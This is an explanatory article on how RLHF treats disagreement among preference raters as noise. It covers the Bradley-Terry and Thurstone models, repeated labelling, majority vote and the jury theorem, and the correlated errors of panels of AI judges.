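# Treating rater disagreement as noise around one preference

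## What does it mean to treat disagreement as noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Developers show people two outputs of the system, ask which one is better, and use many such answers to guide further training. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training language models.

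People who judge the same two outputs often disagree. Developers who use the standard methods treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of one preference that everybody shares. A dissenting answer then counts as a measurement error, and with enough answers the errors average out. The assumption of a shared preference is easy to overlook because it is part of the formula that turns answers into a training signal.

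### From labels to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first take a language model that has only learned to continue text and train it on questions paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

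The comparisons come from raters, who may be paid workers, users of the product, or other AI models. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and that recorded choice is called a pairwise label. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers it. In early work at Anthropic, raters used an eight-point scale with a strong preference for one response at each end, but the researchers reduced these ratings to binary choices before training on them. Developers often buy human labels from specialist vendors, whose workers follow detailed written instructions. Lambert gives six weeks of weekly deliveries as a typical contract.

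In its simplest form, a preference dataset is a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It may not show who made each choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to estimate each rater's reliability and tests it on two datasets, only one of which identifies the raters.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. It scores both responses in a pair, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater will choose the first (the Bradley-Terry model, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores estimate latent rewards, which are underlying values that nobody observes directly. The reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input,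 so it has no information about the rater.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward whatever scored well. Developers also penalise drift away from the starting model, because hard optimisation against an imperfect score tends to find its flaws. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes such a penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal as

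$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 5$, a response that scores one point above a rival becomes about 148 times more likely relative to that rival than it was at the start, while a half-point lead gives a factor of about 12. The size of the gap matters a lot, and Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

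Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It solves the same optimisation problem and makes the same assumption about what a label is.

### The stable-target assumption

Halpern and colleagues describe that view bluntly: raters are interchangeable, and conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common ground truth. To state it exactly, fix one prompt and two responses, $a$ and $b$. Suppose there are $n$ labels on this pair, and let $L_k$ equal 1 if label $k$ favours $a$ and 0 if it favours $b$. The stable-target assumption is that

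$$L_1,\dots,L_n \ \text{are independent, and}\quad \Pr(L_k = 1) = p \ \text{ for every } k,$$

whoever gives label $k$ and whenever they give it. Statisticians call this a series of Bernoulli draws: tosses of one coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The number $p$ is the preference probability, and its distance from one half is the margin. Different pairs can have different coins. Within a pair, there is only one.

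As people use it in practice, the assumption bundles four claims:

1. All raters share one target. If two raters could each judge the pair a thousand times afresh, both would pick $a$ about equally often.
2. The target stays put over time and across wordings. It makes no difference whether the rater answers on Monday or Friday, or whether the form asks for the "better" or the "more helpful" response.
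3. Errors are independent. One rater's slip carries no information about whether the next rater will slip.
4. Errors do not lean to one side. A careless rater is as likely to err toward the longer response as toward the shorter one.

These claims can fail separately. Two raters with opposite but steady tastes violate only the claim that raters share a target. A rater whose standards shift over a long session violates the claim that the target is fixed. Lambert mentions this case, in which a rater's preference changes over many examples labeled in a row while the designers still assume the labels are independent. If a whole team misreads the same line in its instructions, its members' errors are correlated.

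The claim about leaning is different because the formula doesn't contain it. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and every rater has the same mild bias toward length and picks the longer one 60% of the time. The labels are then Bernoulli draws with $p = 0.6$. More labels of the same kind would estimate $p$ more precisely, but no number of them would reveal that $p$ doesn't match what the developers meant by "better". The example is only slightly artificial, since Lambert lists verbosity, formatting and the opening words of a response among the things known to sway raters.

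A second, weaker reading of $p$ causes much confusion. Halpern and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $a$. If a new rater is drawn at random for each label, the labels fit the displayed formula even when every rater has a settled opinion and never errs. A 70–30 split could arise because every rater chooses $a$ with probability 70%, or because 70% of raters always choose $a$ and 30% always choose $b$. It is natural to call the 30% noise only in the first case.

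### Three things one might want to recover

Developers can hope to learn three quantities from labels on a pair, and it helps to keep them apart. The least demanding is which response is better, which is just the sign of $p - \tfrac12$. A more demanding one is $p$ itself. The most demanding is the latent reward gap, $r_a - r_b$. (The rewards themselves are out of reach, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.)

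| Preference probability | Better response | Reward gap, logistic curve | Reward gap, normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | $a$ | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | $a$ | 2.94 | 1.64 |

Both rows have the same winner, though raters are nearly indifferent in one and nearly unanimous in the other. The last two columns show that even perfect knowledge of $p$ doesn't determine the reward gap, because the gap also depends on the curve chosen to link rewards to probabilities. The logistic curve makes the larger gap nearly fifteen times the smaller, and the normal curve makes it about thirteen times. These ratios don't depend on the units of reward, which are arbitrary.

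Majority vote replaces several labels on a pair with the most common answer, so it records only which response won. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote leave the same record. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems discard the vote share on purpose, on the grounds that it is noise. This is a reasonable way to pick winners, but a stranger way to prepare data for training in which the size of the gap between responses determines how much the language model changes.

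### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* begins with a single observer. When one person repeatedly judges which of two weights is heavier, or which of two handwriting specimens is better, the answers vary. Thurstone proposed that the impression each specimen produces varies around a most common value. How often one specimen is chosen over the other then shows how far apart their most common values are. The model for one observer thus already treats differing answers as random variation around fixed quantities, and it provides a way to calculate the distance between those quantities.

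Thurstone saw that moving from one observer to a group required an extra assumption, that the observers share a target. He thought this was probably safe for lifted weights. For handwriting or English composition it was "not so certain", and he accepted it provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen. The possibility of such a split is the assumption's main weakness, and Thurstone identified it some ninety years before anyone applied the assumption to chatbots.

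The formula that reward models use has a different origin. At the end of the 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players from an incomplete tournament. He gave each player a strength and made the chance of a win depend only on the two players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) list many later uses in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, including animal behaviour, wine tasting, university rankings and language models. They note that, given the strengths, outcomes between a pair of items are independent binomial draws.

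In chess, the formula's subscripts refer to the two players, and no rater decides who wins. When researchers applied the formula to judgements of wine or prose, they used the subscripts for the wines or texts and did not add one for the rater.

A third strand comes from the labelling of facts. When researchers need to know what an image shows, they often ask several workers and keep the most common answer as the "gold" label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes other methods. Some teams have the workers discuss an item until they agree, while others take disagreement as a sign that the item is hard and remove it. Kraus and Kroll write that these methods all assume labels uncover a single hidden value that disagreement has obscured. Some researchers have disputed this assumption even for language tasks that seem to have right answers. *Expert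 Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) recounts the CrowdTruth project's argument that workers often disagree because the item is ambiguous.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined these strands in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), training software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function as the "latent factor" behind these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula but allowing a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, however obvious the comparison. That caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. The 10% also contains most of the assumption that disagreement is noise, since it is the same for every contractor, stays constant throughout, and splits evenly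 between the two clips.

The assumption was close to true in that setting. The games had real scores, hidden from the agent, so a contractor who preferred the worse-scoring clip had usually made a mistake. On most of the games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of perfect labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the worse results, along with human error and an uneven pace of work.

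*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then applied the method to text, with raters picking the best of four passages, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. Both kept the formula, although their text tasks had no hidden game score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still presents Bradley-Terry as describing how a noisy or unreliable labeller answers.

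### Tastes and facts

The assumption caught on partly because it is convenient. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, and assuming a single shared preference provides one. A team can also pool labels from many workers without tracking who they are, and spend its budget on new pairs instead of asking about the same pair again. The assumption also suits comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues chose mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

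Treating disagreement as noise has a further justification when the question is factual. If workers count how often the name Susan occurs in a document, somebody can recount and show that the dissenters are wrong. Tastes can't be checked this way. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* describes its proportions as "merely proportions of similar judgments", not of correct ones. Anyone who treats similar judgments as correct has to defend that step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an everyday case in which one user values a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too wordy, though neither has misread anything.

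Work on preference labels still uses the vocabulary of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 321,600 human-labelled samples, at about 39%, while acknowledging that preference labels rest on subjective evaluation. If raters share a target, that figure estimates how many labels are mistakes, but if they don't, it may combine mistakes and differing preferences in unknown proportions.

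Getting raters to agree doesn't remove the difficulty. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that classified television programmes by their level of violence and worked hard to make the labels consistent. The team succeeded, but the labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Treating disagreement as noise can be reasonable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that captures those views without distortion. They expect many comparisons to meet these conditions, particularly where one response is plainly better. But one dataset can contain very different kinds of comparison, with all the labels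 stored in the same format. Lambert contrasts a question about who the president is with a choice between two short poems about a goldfish. If raters disagree about the president, some of them are wrong, but if they disagree about the poems, they may all be right about what they like.

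## Where does the randomness in a preference label come from?

Suppose that 70% of the labels on a pair favour response $a$ and 30% favour $b$, so that $p$ is about 0.7. Very different groups of raters could have produced those labels. Here are three, each an extreme case:

- Torn raters. Everybody finds the choice close and leans a little toward $a$. Anyone who judged the pair a thousand times afresh would pick $a$ about 700 times.
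- Split raters. Seventy percent of people always pick $a$ and the other 30% always pick $b$. Nobody wavers.
- Slipping raters. Everybody prefers $a$, but 30% of the time a rater misreads something or clicks the wrong button, and the label comes out as $b$.

If we pick 1,000 people at random from a large pool and ask each for one label, each label favours $a$ with probability 0.7, independently of the rest, in all three cases. Any particular sequence of 700 votes for $a$ and 300 for $b$ therefore has the same probability in each case, $0.7^{700}\times 0.3^{300}$. Labels from a million more people would give a more precise estimate of $p$, but they would not show which case produced them.

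Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no test can reliably tell two such groups apart using only anonymous either-or labels. For at least one of the groups, any test gives the wrong answer at least half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

They also allow for raters who have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. If such raters pick at random, our 70–30 split could come from a pool in which 40% of people prefer $a$ and 60% don't care. Half of the indifferent people click $b$, giving it 30% of the votes even though nobody prefers it.

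Data with about one label per rater is common. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite LM Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

### Asking the same rater twice

If every rater judged the pair again after forgetting their first answer, a torn rater would pick $a$ both times with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $b$ both times with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the two answers would match 58% of the time. A slipping rater's answers would match at the same rate, while a split rater would always give the same answer.

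| Raters | $a$ twice | $b$ twice | One of each | Answers match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torn | 49% | 9% | 42% | 58% |
| Split | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Slipping | 49% | 9% | 42% | 58% |

Real groups will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the same idea gives a measure for them. Let $P_i$ be the chance that rater $i$ picks $a$, so that $p$ is the average of $P_i$ over the pool. Two labels from different raters disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two labels from one rater disagree with probability $2P_i(1-P_i)$, which we then average over raters. Subtracting gives

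$$2p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}\big[2P_i(1-P_i)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(P_i).$$

The right-hand side is zero when all raters have the same chance of picking $a$, and it grows as they differ. So the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree measures the between-rater part of the randomness, and the rest is within-rater. For torn or slipping raters the gap is $42\% - 42\% = 0$, and for split raters it is the full 42%. If half the pool picks $a$ 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, $p$ is still 0.7, but one person's two answers disagree 34% of the time on average, and the gap is 8 points. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same identity on a different scale.

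Repeating a question can show whether a rater's answer persists, but not whether it is right. Someone who misunderstood the instructions and picks $b$ every time gives the same labels as someone with a settled preference for $b$. Saravanan and colleagues therefore do not treat all persistent disagreement as legitimate difference of opinion.

No amount of repetition can also distinguish a rater who is torn between two options from one who has a clear preference but sometimes slips, which matters for whether to call the randomness "noise". A thousand answers from either rater can look like a thousand tosses of a 70–30 coin. The raters differ in what they think of their answers afterwards, and the frequencies don't show that.

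A "no preference" button can help distinguish indifference from misclicks, because an indifferent rater can press it, while a rater who is about to misclick has no reason to. Saravanan and colleagues show that the button reveals the share of forced choices, which repeated labels alone do not, but that detecting lasting differences still requires repeated labels. The button helps only partly with torn raters, who may feel a definite preference each time they are asked but a different one the next week.

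*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money and answered some questions more than once. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90% of participants changed at least one answer. When each question was asked three times in a row, and participants were told this in advance, 71% still gave different answers. A slip is a poor explanation for changing one's mind under those conditions. On some questions participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Nearly all of this happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. When asked why they had switched, most said they did it on purpose, typically to hedge.

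I would not carry those percentages over to text... 

or at least not directly, because a rater's pay doesn't depend on which response wins, so there is nothing to hedge. The interpretation also rests on an assumption, which Agranov and Ortoleva state openly, that people's tastes hold still between consecutive questions. But the concentration on close calls is informative. It counts against a slip rate that is the same for every comparison, like the constant 10% in Christiano and colleagues' model.

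### Reward plus a random term

The usual derivation of a preference probability starts with a latent reward and adds something random to it. When a rater looks at response $a$, the impression it makes is

$$U_a = r_a + \varepsilon_a,$$

and likewise $U_b = r_b + \varepsilon_b$. The rewards are fixed and the $\varepsilon$ terms vary. The rater picks whichever response makes the better impression, so

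$$p = \Pr(U_a > U_b) = \Pr(\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a < r_a - r_b).$$

The preference probability is therefore the chance that the random difference is less than the reward gap. Getting a formula for it requires choosing a distribution for the random terms.

Thurstone chose the normal distribution. If both terms are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and

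$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. With $p = 0.7$ the gap comes to $0.74\sigma$. Thurstone also wrote a more general version in which the two random terms are correlated. A rater in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting specimens at once, and whatever lifts both equally cancels out of the comparison. Contrast works the other way: one unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference.

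The Bradley-Terry model comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which $\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. To find $p$, take each possible value $u$ of $U_a$, multiply its density by the chance that $U_b$ falls below it, and add up. Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ turns the sum into an easy integral:

$$p = \int_0^\infty e^{r_a}\, e^{-t\,(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b})}\,dt = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

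With $p = 0.7$ the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

Psychologists arrived at the Gumbel distribution by working backwards from the logistic formula to find random terms that would produce it, not because raters' impressions looked like it. Yellott (1977) recounts this history in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. He proved that other, less appealing distributions also produce the formula for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes the only one when people also choose among three options at a time. So even if we knew every pairwise probability exactly, we couldn't determine the distribution of the random terms from them.

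The size of the random terms is just as hard to determine. If they are $s$ times larger, the formula depends on $(r_a - r_b)/s$, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and the noise scale by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. A gap of 0.85 with a scale of 1 gives the same label probabilities as a gap of 8.5 with a scale of 10, so labels from raters who barely care about a prompt can look the same as labels from raters who care a great deal but judge badly.

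The drift-diffusion model from psychology, which describes how a person makes a single decision, also yields the Bradley-Terry form. The person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and answers when the total reaches a threshold $h$ on either side. If $v$ is the person's utility for $a$ minus their utility for the other option, they pick $a$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2hv})$. A more careful rater has a higher threshold, and doubling it would raise a 70% chance of picking $a$ to 84% with no change in preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the model because it also predicts how long an answer takes. Stronger preferences produce faster answers, so response times carry information about preference strength that the choice alone lacks, but standard preference datasets don't record them.

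In the evidence-accumulation account, the randomness is within one person. The formula $r + \varepsilon$ alone allows $\varepsilon$ to vary from one occasion to the next or from one person to the next. Thurstone defined the psychological scale so that a single observer's impressions would be normally distributed on it. That definition doesn't guarantee any particular distribution of impressions across a group, which is why he needed his extra assumption for groups.

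### Deterministic raters with personal biases

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that the papers that brought Bradley-Terry into language-model training did not explain what makes a label random, and they offer an explanation in which no rater is random.

Each response has a fixed utility, $r_a$ or $r_b$. Rater $i$ adds a personal bias to each, $\delta_i(a)$ and $\delta_i(b)$, and picks $a$ exactly when

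$$r_a + \delta_i(a) > r_b + \delta_i(b).$$

Chance enters only when the developer draws a rater from the pool. Take the reward gap of 0.85 again. A rater whose biases favour $b$ by 0.5 picks $a$ every time, and a rater whose biases favour $b$ by 1 picks $b$ every time. If the differences in bias follow a standard logistic distribution across the pool, 30% of raters favour $b$ by more than 0.85. The probability that a randomly drawn rater picks $a$ is then

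$$\Pr\big(\delta_i(b)-\delta_i(a) < r_a-r_b\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

which is Bradley-Terry. Normally distributed differences give Thurstone's curve instead.

Sun and colleagues give each response its own independent Gumbel bias, which makes the difference between any two biases logistic. With three responses, the bias difference between $a$ and $c$ must equal the difference between $a$ and $b$ plus the difference between $b$ and $c$. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but these two differences both include the bias of $b$, so they aren't independent, and their sum is logistic.

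This is the split group from the start of the section, with a full distribution of tastes instead of two camps. It predicts that a rater who sees the same pair again will always give the same answer, and that no rater will have circular preferences, because each rater has a fixed personal score for every response. If the random terms were instead redrawn for every comparison, a rater facing three equally good responses would give circular answers a quarter of the time (preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, or the reverse).

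The independence assumption is harder to accept when the random terms come from people. A rater who likes short answers likes them on most prompts. If the terms were independent, knowing that a rater had chosen the shorter response fifty times in a row would not help us predict the fifty-first choice.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula follows if the scores are deterministic and the comparison is random. A good fit to Bradley-Terry is therefore not evidence for either account, and people probably combine them. Aiyer and Shao, like Echenique and colleagues, assume that each person has their own utilities and that each answer varies randomly around them.

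### What counts as noise

The sum $r_a + \delta_i(a)$ can be read as how much rater $i$ likes response $a$, which makes $r_a$ the centre of the pool's likings, up to a constant. The terms "oracle utility" and "bias" suggest a truth and departures from it, but the algebra doesn't require that. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes the same structure in more neutral terms, as a public utility that everyone shares and a private utility that varies across the population.

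The "fixed target" depends on which group is rating, which we can see by asking what would change $p$.

| Raters | What stays fixed | What would move $p$ | Is a vote for $b$ a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torn | Each person's lean toward $a$ | People changing their minds | No |
| Split | The share of the pool on each side | Recruiting from a different pool | Only by a standard outside the raters |
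| Slipping | Everyone's preference for $a$ | More time, clearer instructions | Yes, by the rater's own standard |

When raters make careless mistakes, $p$ reflects both their preference and how often they slip. A better-run labelling project could raise it from 0.7 to 0.95 without changing anyone's preference, so $p$ isn't really the target. "Noise" is the right word for the 30% here, because raters would take those labels back if they saw them again.

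Torn raters wouldn't retract their answers, because each one honestly reported how the choice struck them at the time. We can still call the variation noise if the goal is to measure how far they lean toward $a$, since it averages out. But the votes for $b$ aren't errors, and changing them to $a$ would turn a slight lean into a firm preference.

When raters are split, calling one side biased requires an argument from outside the data. If raters are asked which of two programs runs, those who consistently pick the broken one are still wrong, and "bias" describes them well. There is no such standard of correctness for which of two poems is better, which is why Thurstone counted similar judgements rather than correct ones.

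Statisticians also use "noise" in a weaker sense, for any variation a model leaves unexplained. In that sense all three groups are noisy, and which group produced the labels makes no difference to predicting the next anonymous one. It does matter when someone acts on the labels. A system that always gives response $a$ suits all the slipping raters, and the torn ones lose little, but 30% of the split raters always get the response they don't want.

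## When does majority vote recover the target?

If response $a$ gets 70% of the labels on a pair in the long run, a single label still has a 30% chance of going to $b$, whether the raters are undecided, disagree with each other or make mistakes. Collecting several labels and keeping the most common answer reduces the risk of choosing $b$, and if the labels are independent, we can calculate by how much. The target here is only the more probable response under $p$, not the value of $p$ or the reward gap.

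### Independent votes

Take an odd number $n$ of raters, so that there are no ties, and let each favour $a$ independently with probability $p > \tfrac12$. The chance of exactly $k$ votes for $a$ is $\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Response $a$ wins when $k$ is at least $(n+1)/2$, so the majority finds the right response with probability

$$A_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For three raters this is $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, which at $p = 0.7$ comes to $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$.

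| Raters | $p = 0.55$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 11 | 0.633 | 0.922 | >0.999 |
| 25 | 0.694 | 0.983 | >0.999 |
| 101 | 0.844 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

Five raters are plenty for a lopsided pair. For a 55–45 pair they are barely better than one.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how the required number of votes depends on the margin. The majority can go wrong only if the share of votes for $a$ falls short of $p$ by at least $p - \tfrac12$. For $n$ independent votes, the chance of a shortfall of $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, so

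$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}.$$

Getting the right-hand side down to 5% takes 10 votes at $p = 0.9$, 38 at $p = 0.7$ and 600 at $p = 0.55$. These numbers are higher than necessary, and the exact formula gives 3, 17 and about 270. But the bound correctly implies that halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. At $p = 0.51$, even the exact formula gives nearly 7,000.

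The extra votes needed to settle a near-tie are probably not worth paying for. If 51% of the pool would pick $a$, giving everyone $b$ by mistake disappoints only slightly more people than giving everyone $a$. Most of the harm from a narrow win comes from discarding the margin, for instance by training a reward model on majority labels.

### The jury theorem

The table illustrates a result that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give its simplest modern form. A group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is objectively correct. There are two premises about the voters:

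- Independence: whether one voter is correct has no bearing on whether another is.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of being correct, and $p$ is above one half.

A larger group is therefore more likely to choose correctly, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

To see why larger groups do better, add two voters to a group of $2m-1$. They can change the outcome only if the group was one vote from the edge and both newcomers vote against the side that was ahead. Subtracting the chance that they spoil a correct result from the chance that they rescue a wrong one gives a net gain of

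$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1).$$

At $p = 0.7$, going from three voters to five adds $3 \times 0.21^2 \times 0.4 = 0.053$ to the probability that the majority is correct, as in the table. The sign of the change depends only on $2p-1$, so if voters are wrong more often than right, every extra pair makes the majority less likely to be correct.

Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. The arithmetic also works without it. If we define "correct" as "what most of the pool prefers", a randomly drawn rater is competent by definition, and majority vote among such raters reliably finds what most of the pool prefers, even when raters are split and no answer is independently correct. In that case, the theorem can't show that the dissenters made a mistake.

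The wording of a question affects whether its answers are more naturally read as preferences or as judgments of fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union elicits a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to ask about a fact. Rating forms differ in much the same way when one asks which response the rater likes and another asks which response is better, but the labels they produce look identical.

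The requirement that raters be equally competent also matters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to listen to the best rater alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a worse case, in which each new rater is so much less competent than the last that a huge group does no better than a coin toss. If developers draw raters at random from a fixed pool in which everybody beats a coin toss, larger groups are again more reliable.

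### Counting correlated votes

Independence is the harder condition to meet. For example, AI judges trained on largely the same text tend to misjudge the same pairs.

Let $E_k$ equal 1 when rater $k$ gets a pair wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each rater's errors have variance $v$ across pairs, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The average of the $n$ error indicators combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

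$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar E) = \frac{n v + n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With $m$ independent raters the variance would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 3.6. No number of raters is equivalent to more than $1/\rho = 5$ independent ones.

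In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panels mix families in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Most of Kohli's items are language-inference questions, not preferences between responses. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

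Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if its members voted independently. To do this, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated votes at those rates with no other connection between judges. As a check on a preference task, Kohli ran the panel on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is designated as better.

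| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Majority if independent | Shortfall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

On the language-inference items, nine judges provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the majority vote was roughly 8 to 22 points less accurate than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. Using judges from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the most closely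 correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

In some of these apparent errors, the judges may have sided with a human minority rather than made a mistake. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had given the same answer as the panel. This objection applies less to the RewardBench result, because its designated answers don't come from a close human vote. The effective number of votes there was still as low as anywhere.

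The effective number of votes measures how precisely a panel's average is known, not how often its majority is right. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, and that they vote independently on each pair. Their errors still correlate across pairs, because everyone errs more on the hard ones. The correlation is 0.107, so the effective number never passes 9.3. Nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the average accuracy here, would give a correct majority 90% of the time. But a large enough panel here would be right on practically every pair, because raters are right more often than not even on the hard pairs.

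The human annotators in Kohli's study show the same effect. Kohli drew labels at random from the answers to each item and estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. For any given item the draws are independent, so the correlation can only come from differences between items. Kohli's simulation accounts for item difficulty, but only in three broad bands. With ten bands, difficulty explained more of the shortfall, though 66% to 87% remained unexplained, depending on the dataset.

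*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar result for panels in its main experiments, which used preference pairs. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but they more often make the same ones. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

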